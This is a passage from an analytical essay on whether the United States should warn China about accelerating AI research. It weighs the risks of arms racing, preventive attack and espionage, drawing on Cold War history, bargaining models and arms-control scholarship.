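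The dates are consistent with both views. Khrushchev seems to have first raised the idea of putting missiles in Cuba in the spring of 1962, and his colleagues approved it in May, seven months after the speech. The speech may have made him feel his weakness more sharply, but it cannot have interfered with a plan that did not yet exist. Before he made the plan, the missiles in Turkey were also becoming operational and Washington had begun a covert campaign against Fidel Castro's government.

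Some events that look like immediate responses to Gilpatric's speech had other causes. The Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history on 30 October 1961, but Khrushchev had announced the test on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke. In the same address, Khrushchev dropped his deadline for settling the status of Berlin, so Gilpatric's speech did not cause that concession either.

### AlphaGo and China's plan of 2017

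In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that began in China. On 12 October the White House published a report on AI policy and another on AI research strategy. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player who led the world rankings. On 20 July China's State Council released its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030.

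The investor Kai-Fu Lee later popularised the idea that AlphaGo was China's Sputnik moment. The order of events and some evidence of how Chinese experts reacted are consistent with this idea. Patell and Guest quote a 2025 study by Xiao, which found that Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power, although a private company owned DeepMind. The researchers could therefore treat a victory at Go as news about the United States government.

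Chinese planning had begun before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. The State Council's "Internet Plus" guidelines of July 2015 already listed AI among their priorities. Four Chinese government bodies issued a three-year AI programme in May 2016, two months after the match and five months before the American reports. They could hardly have prepared all of it in two months. AlphaGo may well have made the 2017 plan more ambitious or helped its supporters win arguments, but it did not start the work. The case that the American reports caused the plan is weaker still. Chinese officials surely read them, but that does not show that the plan would have been smaller without them.

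The effect of China's plan on the United States is easier to see. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to the plan's publication. The Pentagon's budget request for AI more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, after defence contractors had cited China for years as a reason to spend more. OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. What China published in 2017 was an industrial policy, not a warning about AI acceleration, and Americans who wanted money or lighter regulation presented it as a challenge.

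Public statements can also weaken people in the rival state who favour caution. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai that summer complained that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Boasting of a lead in a warning would probably do them similar harm.

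### When provoking the rival is the aim

In Mahnken's strategy of selective disclosure, the revealing state wants to provoke a costly response, whereas in the arguments so far the race has been an unwanted side effect. His example of a successful "dead end" is a group of fast, high-flying American aircraft from the early Cold War, including the XB-70 bomber. Most never entered service, but the Soviet Union built the expensive MiG-25 interceptor and SA-5 missile in response. Neither was well suited to stopping the low-flying bombers that the United States used.

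Mahnken says leaders should consider how much the rival cares about a capability, how its bureaucracy will react, how quickly and cheaply it can find a counter, and whether the revealing state can move on to something new before then. Most of these factors favor revealing AI acceleration. China would care a great deal, a response would be slow and expensive, and the leading state would by definition be moving faster. Mahnken lists autonomy, the ability of machines to act without human control, among the advances that the United States might reveal to make rivals think a capability is closer than they had assumed.

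A plan to exhaust China in this way would have two serious faults. First, as Mahnken himself points out, the Soviet economy was a fraction of the American one, and China's size makes the approach unlikely to work unless the balance of costs heavily favours the United States. The second fault is specific to AI. A Chinese programme to catch up would produce powerful AI, whereas the Soviet effort to build the MiG-25 against a bomber that never entered service was mostly wasted. If the Chinese engineers hurried, their system might be dangerous to Americans as well.

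Green and Long start from a different problem, which is that some secret capabilities stop working once the enemy knows about them. If the United States can disable a missile through a flaw in its software, the owner will repair the flaw as soon as it finds out. *Conceal or Reveal?* argues that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it by other means and when the rival may be unable to counter it. Green and Long's earlier article gives an example of each choice. In the early 1980s the United States allegedly kept secret a programme to disrupt Soviet military communications, because the Soviets could have fixed the weakness fairly easily. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defence radio. It had other ways to listen, and the air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive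 overhaul.

By this rule, a government can disclose that AI acceleration has begun, since an AI laboratory keeps working whether or not Beijing knows about it. This reasoning does not extend to disclosing the laboratory's methods. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's work, suggests that a state can show that it is able to do something while hiding the technical data that explain how.

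A cautious government would probably word its warning to China that way, but deception can take the same form. Green and Long think that in the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked while feeding it false information about how. Mahnken describes a 1984 missile-defence test in which officials reported that an interceptor had found and destroyed its target. The test's directors had illuminated the target to make it easier to find, as part of a wider effort to mislead Moscow about American progress. The Bulletin article cites Missy Cummings, an AI expert, who argues that states can fake AI advances with relative ease and so tempt others into copying something that may be impossible.

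China's government knows these techniques from its own practice. Mahnken notes that it hid new weapons for years and then began to show them off, including an anti-ship missile it paraded in 2015. Its analysts would be especially likely to see an American warning that omitted the methods as bait. That suspicion might reduce the risk of a race, because a government is less likely to spend heavily on a threat it thinks its rival invented. Some risk would remain, because a state without solid information may pay for countermeasures on speculation, as Mahnken observes. A government that suspected a trick would also have little reason to slow its own research in return.

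## The argument that disclosure invites a preventive attack

A rival that believes a warning may decide that it cannot win the race and attack instead. It would sabotage or bomb the leading state's laboratories while it still could, because it would expect that state to use its new strength. This could happen even if both governments would have preferred a peaceful deal.

### Why the two sides may fail to reach a deal

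In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments that weigh costs and benefits ever fight. War is costly, so both sides should prefer some division of whatever they dispute to fighting over it. If each has an even chance of winning everything and expects the war to cost it a tenth of the prize's value, both do better with any division that gives each more than four tenths. Governments sometimes miss such a deal because they bluff about their strength. Better information could prevent that failure, but not one caused by a commitment problem, in which a government can't credibly promise to keep the deal.

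A state whose power is growing can offer generous terms today, but it will want better terms once it is stronger, and no court can hold it to the old ones. The weakening state foresees this and may fight while its chances are still good. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a large, rapid shift in power can cause war even when each side knows everything about the other. The rising state can compensate its rival with a series of concessions if power shifts slowly, but in a fast shift it can't concede enough before the rival's position collapses.

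AI acceleration might shift the balance of power quickly. If so, honest disclosure could cause a war that ignorance would have prevented, because the rival would learn that it was about to become weak while it still had time to attack.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that everything two states dispute is worth 1 in total, with 0.20 at stake today and 0.80 later. The rival has an even chance of winning a war now and would lose 0.10 by fighting, so attacking is worth 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 to it.

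If the rival waits, the leading state can concede everything in dispute today, which is worth 0.20. What the rival gets later depends on AI. If acceleration is real, the rival will be too weak to get any share of the future. If it is not, the rival can expect a 0.40 share. Let *q* now stand for the rival's belief that acceleration is real. Waiting is worth

$$0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.40 \times (1 - q) = 0.52 - 0.32q$$

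The rival attacks when waiting is worth less than 0.40 to it, which happens once *q*, its estimate of the chance of acceleration, exceeds 0.375. A rival that puts the chance at 30% values waiting at 0.424 and stays at peace. If a warning raises its estimate to 60%, waiting is worth only 0.328 and it attacks.

The leader can also pair its warning with a guarantee that the rival will get a 0.30 share of the future. Waiting is then worth 0.20 + (0.80 × 0.30) = 0.44 to the rival even at *q* = 1, so it has no motive to attack. Raising the cost of war from 0.10 to 0.30 also removes the motive, because attacking is then worth 0.20, no more than a rival certain of acceleration gets by waiting without the guarantee.

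But the rival may doubt the guarantee. Suppose a broken guarantee would leave the rival with nothing. If it is certain that acceleration is real, it must put the chance of the leader keeping its word at 83% or more for waiting to be at least as good as war. If it puts the chance of acceleration at 60%, that threshold falls to 50%. A government that describes the evidence for acceleration, including its gaps, therefore needs less trust from its rival than one that announces certain victory.

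This highly simplified example assumes that the rival is a single actor who weighs its options carefully, and that an attack means a war in which the winner takes everything. A rival could instead try sabotage, which risks much smaller losses than war and usually only delays the other state's progress.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some writers want to use the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. This is the approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and model it on mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They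 could start with spying and covert cyberattacks, and eventually bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to damage. A state that expects sabotage has a reason not to attempt a breakaway lead.

In such a world, a rival told that AI acceleration had begun would take it to mean that the bid for dominance had begun. A government might avoid giving that impression by announcing a slowdown at the same time, if the rival could see that the slowdown was real.

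Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for the American research organisation RAND. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, one of the three argues that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The same writer also doubts that either side's intelligence on the other's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

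The evidence from inside the companies supports that doubt. Even METR, working with Anthropic's own data, was not sure how much the company's research had sped up, and Chinese intelligence would have to judge from outside. An official American warning might therefore pose a danger that the published figures do not, because it would give Beijing the clear threshold it lacks. Silence is also risky, because a government that cannot see the threshold may imagine that the other side has crossed it.

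Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give a different reason to fear an attack. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. A rational rival, they argue, would then have reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. They allow exceptions if the rival does not understand what superintelligence would do, the project stays secret, or the rival believes it can win the race itself.

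A warning could remove all three exceptions if it explained the stakes, revealed the project and admitted to a long lead. But Katzke and Futerman think a project on the necessary scale probably could not stay secret anyway. If so, a government that stays silent is mostly relying on its rival to keep misunderstanding a project the rival can already see.

### Why a rival would probably hold back

The most direct study of the question is Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Another version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

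According to the study, the risk depends on four things: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable (quoted in Clark, 2025, *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders). The risk is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for the first state to develop it. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, leaders may feel they have time to catch up.

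Clark worries that leaders who understand powerful AI may be more willing to attack, even though most people think it would be crazy to keep leaders uninformed about it. His worry applies to a warning only to the extent that the warning changes what the rival's leaders believe. It also applies to the government that issues the warning, because its own officials will have just learned how much they could gain by staying ahead.

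That second worry is more serious given the study's other main finding. Burdette and Demelash judge that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A rival warned by the leading state might therefore prepare to defend its own data centres. It could find support for its fear of attack in American publications such as *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington security think tank CNAS on how AGI could shape competition between the United States and China. Its author, Jacob Stokes, advises the American government to consider strikes on Chinese data centres if a surprise breakthrough brings China close to AGI first. Data centres are already military targets. Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

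Nuclear weapons are the main reason to expect restraint from both sides. Fearon's essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI will not end mutual vulnerability. A state with AGI could be safe from retaliation only if it could destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or stop nearly all of them from arriving. To destroy them, it would need thousands of uncertain steps to go right in an operation it could never rehearse. The rival could add decoys, keep its launchers moving and cut its command systems off from outside networks. If missile defences became nearly perfect, the rival could smuggle small bombs into the other country.

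Fearon points to North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy but is quite safe from invasion. If he is right, the worked example is too pessimistic in assuming that the weaker state gets nothing later. In that example, a guaranteed quarter of the future is enough to make waiting as good as war, and a state with a secure nuclear arsenal may be able to count on that share without trusting anyone's promise. The leading state's own arsenal also makes a large attack on its laboratories extremely dangerous for the attacker.

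He does allow that AGI might improve a first strike's odds of success without making it reliable, and that states would respond by building more weapons or keeping them in riskier postures. He thinks a calculated attack out of the blue is unlikely, and worries more that in an intense crisis, each side will fear that the other is about to strike first.

The political scientist Karl Mueller, in the same collection, cautions that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not those beliefs are sound. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI would bring few easy victories in war, which should make preventive conflict over it unlikely, but only to the extent that policymakers share this view of the technology.

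China's leaders may also not want to stop American research. Mueller suggests they could let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy the results and put them to better use. In that case, they would want spies inside the laboratories and would have no reason to wreck them. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

Together, these arguments imply that a large missile attack in response to a warning is very unlikely. They apply less to quieter attacks. Mueller thinks that below some uncertain threshold, a state could carry out limited or ambiguous attacks with little risk of nuclear retaliation. Beijing could corrupt software, damage a power supply or threaten researchers, and deny responsibility. Such attacks would probably delay the work only slightly, but they could start a larger conflict if the United States traced them.

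### Whether ambiguity is worse

Sarah Kreps, another political scientist in the collection, thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments do not know what their rivals have or intend. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises while deeply uncertain about each other. She argues that states would be less likely to assume the worst if they could follow one another's progress through published evaluations and the visible use of computing power. She would even prefer AGI to arrive sooner, because that would shorten the period of uncertainty.

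Kreps is persuasive about mistaken fears, such as the fear of a missile gap. In the worked example, accurate information that lowered *q* from 0.60 to 0.30 would remove the rival's motive to attack.

But clarity cannot help when the fear is correct, because the kind of war Powell describes happens between governments that fully understand each other. Kreps also assumes enough openness for governments to track progress, although she concedes that a state that opens up may lose out to one that stays secretive. Miles Brundage, an AI policy specialist who also writes in the collection, objects to speed itself because hurried companies and countries cut corners on safety. A government could accept Kreps's case for telling the rival more without accepting her case for going faster.

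### Making an attack less attractive

Mueller sets out three strategies for discouraging preventive attacks.

He calls the first "protect and preempt". A state can spread its data centres out, guard them, hide them or keep spare capacity, so that an attack would achieve little. This works even if the rival believes none of the state's promises, but the state must spend most of the money in advance and may slow its own research. The strategy can extend to striking the rival's means of attack first, which risks starting the war it was meant to prevent. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop the defensive half into a strategy they call AGI Rideout, under which the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons.

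Under "threaten and respond", a state promises to retaliate if attacked. A threat to wreck the rival's AI industry may not deter it, because a rival that is losing the race might accept damage to its own weaker programme in exchange for damage to the leader's. The threat also fails if the rival expects to stay anonymous.

"Reassure and reward" makes peace more attractive, for example through shared technology or more openness about research. Mueller doubts that China would welcome American leadership in AI on any terms now on offer. He still thinks reassurance matters, because leaders who expect only decline may risk war, as Japan's did in 1941.

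The strategies can conflict. A state that hides its data centres to protect them looks less open, and one that shares technology to reassure a rival may strengthen that rival. Mueller finds fewer conflicts in making the industry resilient and getting better at tracing secret attacks. A government could do both before issuing a warning, without needing the rival's trust. He also advises a leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival, which is good advice for anyone drafting a warning. He admits that companies seeking investment will keep overselling it whatever the government does.

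### Promises that could accompany a warning

Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could believably promise not to threaten other countries' survival if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a superiority large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep that superiority. The promise would not require the United States to slow its research.

They identify two difficulties. The power-shift problem is that a promise has to hold in a future where the United States is much stronger. A fine that would hurt today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer, and good behaviour under today's pressures is weak evidence of what a government would do without them. The type-shift problem is that intentions change, either because a new president takes over or because domination becomes more tempting once it is possible.

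Because of these problems, a government can't, for example, prove that it means well just by spending a large sum up front. A government that secretly planned to dominate everyone would spend the money too, since it has even more to gain from avoiding an attack while it prepares. Spending is evidence of good intentions only if the government would lose more by breaking its promise or get some of the money back by keeping it.

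Several of the measures that Patell and Guest discuss could go with a warning:

| Measure | How it might reassure China | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks between the governments | They give fresh evidence of American aims as leaders change | Assurances in private cost nothing |
| Written rules telling American AI systems to respect other states' sovereignty | Officials would have to break a public commitment to misuse the systems | Developers cannot yet make AI systems follow such rules reliably |
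| A law making the president consult Congress before a first strike | It raises the political price of an attack | A quick attack by machines might fall outside the wording |
| Closer congressional oversight of secret AI-derived weapons | More people could object to their use | It hints that such weapons are coming |
| American AI chips kept abroad but used remotely | The host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word | The stake may be too small, or the United States might take the chips back by force |

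Talks could start with the warning. The written rules might follow fairly soon, but a new law could take years. Congress enacted none of the three recent war-powers bills that Patell and Guest cite. They describe the arrangement for chips abroad as speculative and far outside normal policy. But it suits the power-shift problem better than a verbal promise does, because access to computing power would probably remain valuable in a world that AI had made rich.

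Patell and Guest warn that some measures could by themselves alarm a rival. If the Pentagon suddenly rewrote its directive on autonomous weapons, for example, foreign analysts might conclude that it knew of some new AI capability. This concern is weaker for a measure that comes with a warning, because the rival has already heard the alarming news. But it suggests that a government should explain such a change when it makes it.

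None of these measures would fully reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain such an advantage and want to use it. Patell and Guest expect real governments to be less sure. A rival may doubt that such dominance is possible, or hope to catch up within a few years, and then a partly credible promise may be enough.

### The American debate over China's bomb

In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), by William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, reconstructs the debate from declassified papers. President Kennedy dreaded a nuclear-armed China. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, sent the defence secretary a list of possible measures that included diplomatic pressure, sabotage, blockade, bombing and even a tactical nuclear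 weapon.

Kennedy looked for partners against China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate a ban on most nuclear tests, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against it or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, discussed commando raids with officials in Washington. Kennedy asked him whether aircraft could really carry several hundred men to a site as far inland as Baotou.

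China's government had announced that it meant to have nuclear weapons, so the Americans were uncertain only about its progress. Spy planes and satellites had photographed several important plants, and by August 1964 analysts were convinced that a site at Lop Nur, in China's western desert, was for nuclear tests. They still thought China would probably not test a bomb until after the end of the year, because they believed it was short of the material for one. China tested one on 16 October, using enriched uranium that the analysts had not expected it to have so soon.

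Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, set out the case against an attack in the spring of 1964. He expected a small Chinese arsenal to make little difference to the military balance, since the United States would remain overwhelmingly stronger and China's leaders would know it. Bombing might delay the programme by a few years, but the Americans could not be sure they had found every important plant, and an unprovoked attack would do them great political harm. On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and he accepted their view. They also wanted to explore joint action with Moscow, but the Soviet ambassador gave them no encouragement.

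In 1964 the United States held back from attacking China, even though China could not retaliate with nuclear weapons and had fallen out with its main ally, the Soviet Union. Either country would face much greater danger if it attacked the other today, because both have nuclear arsenals. US officials in 1964 also faced the problem that critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction describe. They misjudged how close the Chinese programme was to success, even with photographs of the buildings.

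The comparison is weakest on the size of the threat. Robert Johnson could advise patience because he did not expect a Chinese bomb to leave the United States at China's mercy, whereas a rival warned about AI acceleration might conclude that it faced this danger. Governments also sometimes attack, as the United States did when it bombed Iran's nuclear programme in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

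President Johnson's advisers expected to seriously consider attacking China's nuclear plants only if fighting with China began for some other reason. A warning about AI acceleration would likewise be most dangerous during a crisis over Taiwan, when Beijing might already expect to suffer the losses of a war.

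## The argument that disclosure helps spies

A rival that would rather copy American AI than destroy it needs spies, and a warning could help its spies. The rival's leaders might conclude that the secrets are worth more than they had assumed, assign more people to stealing them and accept bigger risks. If the warning named a company or described a project, the spies would also know where to look. Any proof the government offered might reveal part of the method, so the spies would have less left to steal.

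A warning has to impress the rival to work, and that makes theft seem more worthwhile, even if careful wording keeps names and methods out of the warning.

Official confirmation can also make stolen material more believable. Beria suspected his own agents because he feared being lured into huge spending on "work which had no future", according to a KGB officer quoted in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book on the Soviet bomb project. A spy chief with similar doubts about AI could use a US government finding to decide which agents to trust.

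### What each disclosure is worth to a thief

A government can choose how much to reveal, and some facts help a thief far more than others.

| What the government reveals | What a thief gains | How much it helps |
|---|---|---|
| AI acceleration has begun | A reason to spend more on spying | Little |
| How much research has sped up | An estimate of what a theft would be worth | Little |
| The test that measured the speed-up | A way to check progress at home, and clues about which tasks AI does well | Somewhat |
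| The research method | A route that avoids other people's failed experiments | A great deal |
| The model itself | A finished system, ready to work if the thief has enough chips | Most of all |

Disclosure helps a rival much more when it covers the method as well as the test. If a state has a six-month lead and a description of its method saves the rival four months of failed experiments, two-thirds of the lead is gone. A method is also easier to steal than a model, because an engineer can memorize it, whereas stealing a model requires copying a very large file, which guards can watch for.

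### What Fuchs and Hall passed on

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist, belonged to the British bomb team and moved in 1944 to Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory in New Mexico. According to Carnegie Quarterly, he gave the Soviet Union key information on implosion, the use of ordinary explosives to squeeze nuclear material until it detonates. He also supplied a sketch of the bomb showing its components and important dimensions. Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, was 19 when he decided to pass on secrets, and he also told the Soviets about implosion. *Oscar Seborer*, an article from the laboratory, names David Greenglass as another wartime spy there. *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that the project's security officers tapped telephones and read mail but caught none of the spies at Los Alamos.

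Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he suggested promising lines of research at meetings and left them to do the work. He wrote that espionage had let the project bypass "many very labor-intensive phases".

Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet Union are rough. The country tested its first bomb in August 1949, and Carnegie Quarterly reports that it could probably have built one by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, which implies a saving of about two or three years. In 1994, FAS, an association of American scientists, cited estimates of about two years. Wellerstein thinks the saving is hard to measure because the Soviets repeated all the work independently. He adds that most of the work of building a bomb is producing the uranium or plutonium, and Soviet engineers had to figure out most of that themselves.

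The Soviet Union also needed raw uranium, and in August 1945 it did not know where it would find enough. In an interview with the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Holloway said that a Soviet team found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov reportedly said the find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor.

Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI to uranium in a bomb program. A rival that stole American research methods would still need chips to use them, so the theft might save it less time than it hoped. But a rival that copied a model would have the finished product, which is more than Fuchs could provide by describing a bomb.

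The atomic spies began work long before any official disclosure, which weakens the claim that telling a rival causes spying. The British report on the bomb reached Moscow almost four years before Truman spoke to Stalin at Potsdam. Open news may still have played a part. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Soviet researchers learned of foreign progress from a *New York Times* article in 1940, and Soviet agents were reporting on the bomb by the following year. Proof that the bomb worked did increase the demand for secrets, since Stalin's decree after Hiroshima called for more foreign intelligence, but Fuchs had already described the bomb's design to the Soviets by then.

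Some of the spies may even have acted because of the secrecy. Hall said in old age that he had wanted to preserve a balance of power. Wellerstein distrusts this explanation, which came half a century late, and suspects that ego had much to do with it. But FAS suggests that some Western scientists may have passed on secrets to prevent a dangerous imbalance, or even a Western preventive war. An AI researcher who believed that his government was hiding a dangerous lead might leak for the same reason. A warning to the rival would remove that motive, though it would not deter spies who wanted money or preferred the other side.

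### What the Smyth Report released and withheld

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published an account of how it had built the atomic bomb. The physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth wrote it at the request of General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. According to the Nuclear Museum, the account outlined the work at Los Alamos and at the production sites in Tennessee and Washington state, and explained the basic physics of nuclear weapons.

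Groves let Smyth reveal which ways of producing bomb material had worked, and roughly how, because he thought people could easily learn that much from newspapers. Groves held back technical details, and the report did not mention implosion. Critics at the time objected that the broad picture was the valuable part, since a country that knew which methods worked could find the details on its own. In the table's terms, Smyth revealed part of the method.

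The Soviet Union quickly translated the report. The Army's first edition mentioned that by-products of the nuclear reaction had unexpectedly interfered with it and nearly stopped the reactors in Washington state. Someone removed that sentence before Princeton University Press published a new edition in September. The Russian version mostly followed the Princeton text, but in 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish noticed that it included the missing sentence word for word. Kramish thought the translators had compared the two American editions, although a British edition had also kept the sentence. A government that published an account of AI acceleration and then removed part of it would show foreign analysts which part it regretted publishing.

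It is hard to say how much time the report saved Soviet scientists, because they already had Fuchs's material, which revealed more. After the war, many American scientists argued that the only real secret had been that a bomb could work, and that Hiroshima had revealed it. Wellerstein replies that this makes sense if secrecy is meant to preserve a monopoly forever, but Groves and the better-informed generals wanted to make a rival's bomb slower and more expensive to build. That is the better standard for AI, where the whole lead may be only months and delaying a rival by a few months could matter a good deal.

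### Why proof exposes secrets

A government that withholds its methods gives the rival less reason to believe its warning. But what a state must reveal to prove its claims or its compliance may also expose secrets that a rival can exploit, a problem arms control scholars call the transparency-security tradeoff. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this tradeoff is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons.

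In their model, one state could secretly build up its arms and another watches it. Suppose they agree that the first will not arm, and the watcher relies only on its own spies and satellites. If both care about the future almost as much as the present, the agreement can hold when

$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge \lambda G - k$$

The left side is the expected penalty for cheating. λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the watcher detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and *S* is what the two states together would lose if the agreement collapsed. The right side is the temptation to cheat, where *G* is the gain from success and *k* is the cost of trying.

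With invented values of 0.2 for λ, 10 for *S*, 35 for *G* and 1 for *k*, the temptation is 6 and the penalty is 2 + 8τ, so the agreement holds only if the watcher would catch at least half of such efforts. If its spies would catch fewer, it needs inspectors. But inspectors may discover weaknesses that their own country could exploit in a war, so the inspected state may refuse to let them in.

Some spying makes restraint easier. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship. Similarly, a rival that can see that a laboratory has slowed down may be willing to slow down too. But stealing the laboratory's methods narrows its lead, so a government has good reason to guard those methods more closely than news of a pause.

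A refusal to reveal secrets can look like guilt. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work. American officials concluded that he was hiding weapons, but Coe and Vaynman argue that he feared inspectors would learn about his personal security and help the United States overthrow him. Chinese officials could likewise mistake the gaps in an American warning for evidence of guilt.

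Better design can sometimes ease the tradeoff. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting Soviet and American inspectors visit almost any missile-related site at any time, then decided it could not accept its own proposal. The 1987 treaty that eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles allowed narrower inspections. At one production plant, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

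A similar arrangement for AI would let the rival check the size of the speed-up without learning its cause. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could examine everything and report only its conclusion, as METR partly did at Anthropic. But both governments would have to trust the examiner, and China has little reason to trust an American nonprofit that an American company invited in. Spies would also target the examiner, just as the United States reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspection team in Iraq.

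### Why AI is a hard case

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied 24 military technologies to find out why states can limit some and not others. They looked at how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Military and civilian nuclear work look alike, but nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors at a reactor learn little about a country's other weapons. Ships are widely used, but a battleship looks nothing like a cargo vessel, so a rival needs less access to count battleships. Drone and cyber technologies are widely used and their military uses are hard to tell from civilian ones, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", and states have reached almost no agreements to limit them.

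They put AI in the dead zone in their chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, because the same system can plan deliveries for a shop or an army, and proving how a country uses it could require access to the algorithms and training data. They would therefore try to make military uses easier to recognise, for example by running military systems on separate hardware, instead of restricting AI itself.

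Their argument counts more against inspections than against a warning. A treaty partner has to be confident that no forbidden work is happening anywhere, which is harder to establish than a warning that AI research is accelerating. But the risk of spying returns once the rival asks for proof. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell AI, so an outsider who closely examined their automated research could learn commercial secrets and perhaps military ones.

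Katzke and Futerman agree that states probably can't control AI in general, but they are more hopeful about superintelligence, because they expect a superintelligence project's enormous data centres to distinguish it from ordinary civilian AI. Rivals can already see such data centres from space. They also suggest keeping the chips that train these systems separate from those that run military AI, so that inspecting one set reveals little about the other. Satellites are less useful for detecting AI acceleration, since a photograph of a data centre can't show whether its chips are doing research or answering customers' questions.

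Their more important reply is that a large enough shared danger makes some exposure worth accepting. In their illustrative numbers, each state gets 10 from mutual restraint and only 1 from mutual racing, so a state that lost 3 through leaks under mutual restraint would still have 7. Vaynman argues in a later book that states expecting deception have sometimes taken a calculated risk on intensive verification.

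The reply holds only if the agreement survives the leak and both governments believe in the danger. If stolen methods helped the rival cheat and win, the state that had opened up could lose everything. The reply is a good reason to reveal evidence of risk and test results, but it gives little reason to hand over the research method, because the rival can fear the danger without it.

### Theft without a warning

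People have been taking American AI secrets to China without any official warning to prompt them. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while working with Chinese technology companies. To convict him of espionage, prosecutors had to prove that he meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, but not that the government had ordered the theft or received the files.

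Other allegations concern distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month. Both accusations rest largely on evidence from the accusers, who compete with the companies they blame. Distillation can copy much of what a model does, but it does not give the copier the model itself or the method behind it. None of these cases shows that a Chinese spy has stolen a leading American model.

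A bare warning would do little to help Chinese spies, because Chinese intelligence already knows which companies lead and where they work. Beijing might still give AI theft a higher priority if Washington confirmed what the companies have published, but the serious losses would come from a briefing that revealed the research method.

A government could tighten security at AI laboratories before telling a rival about the acceleration, but if the laboratories suddenly stopped publishing, that would also be a clue. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals and inferred that secret work on an atomic bomb was under way.

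## The argument that disclosure makes restraint possible

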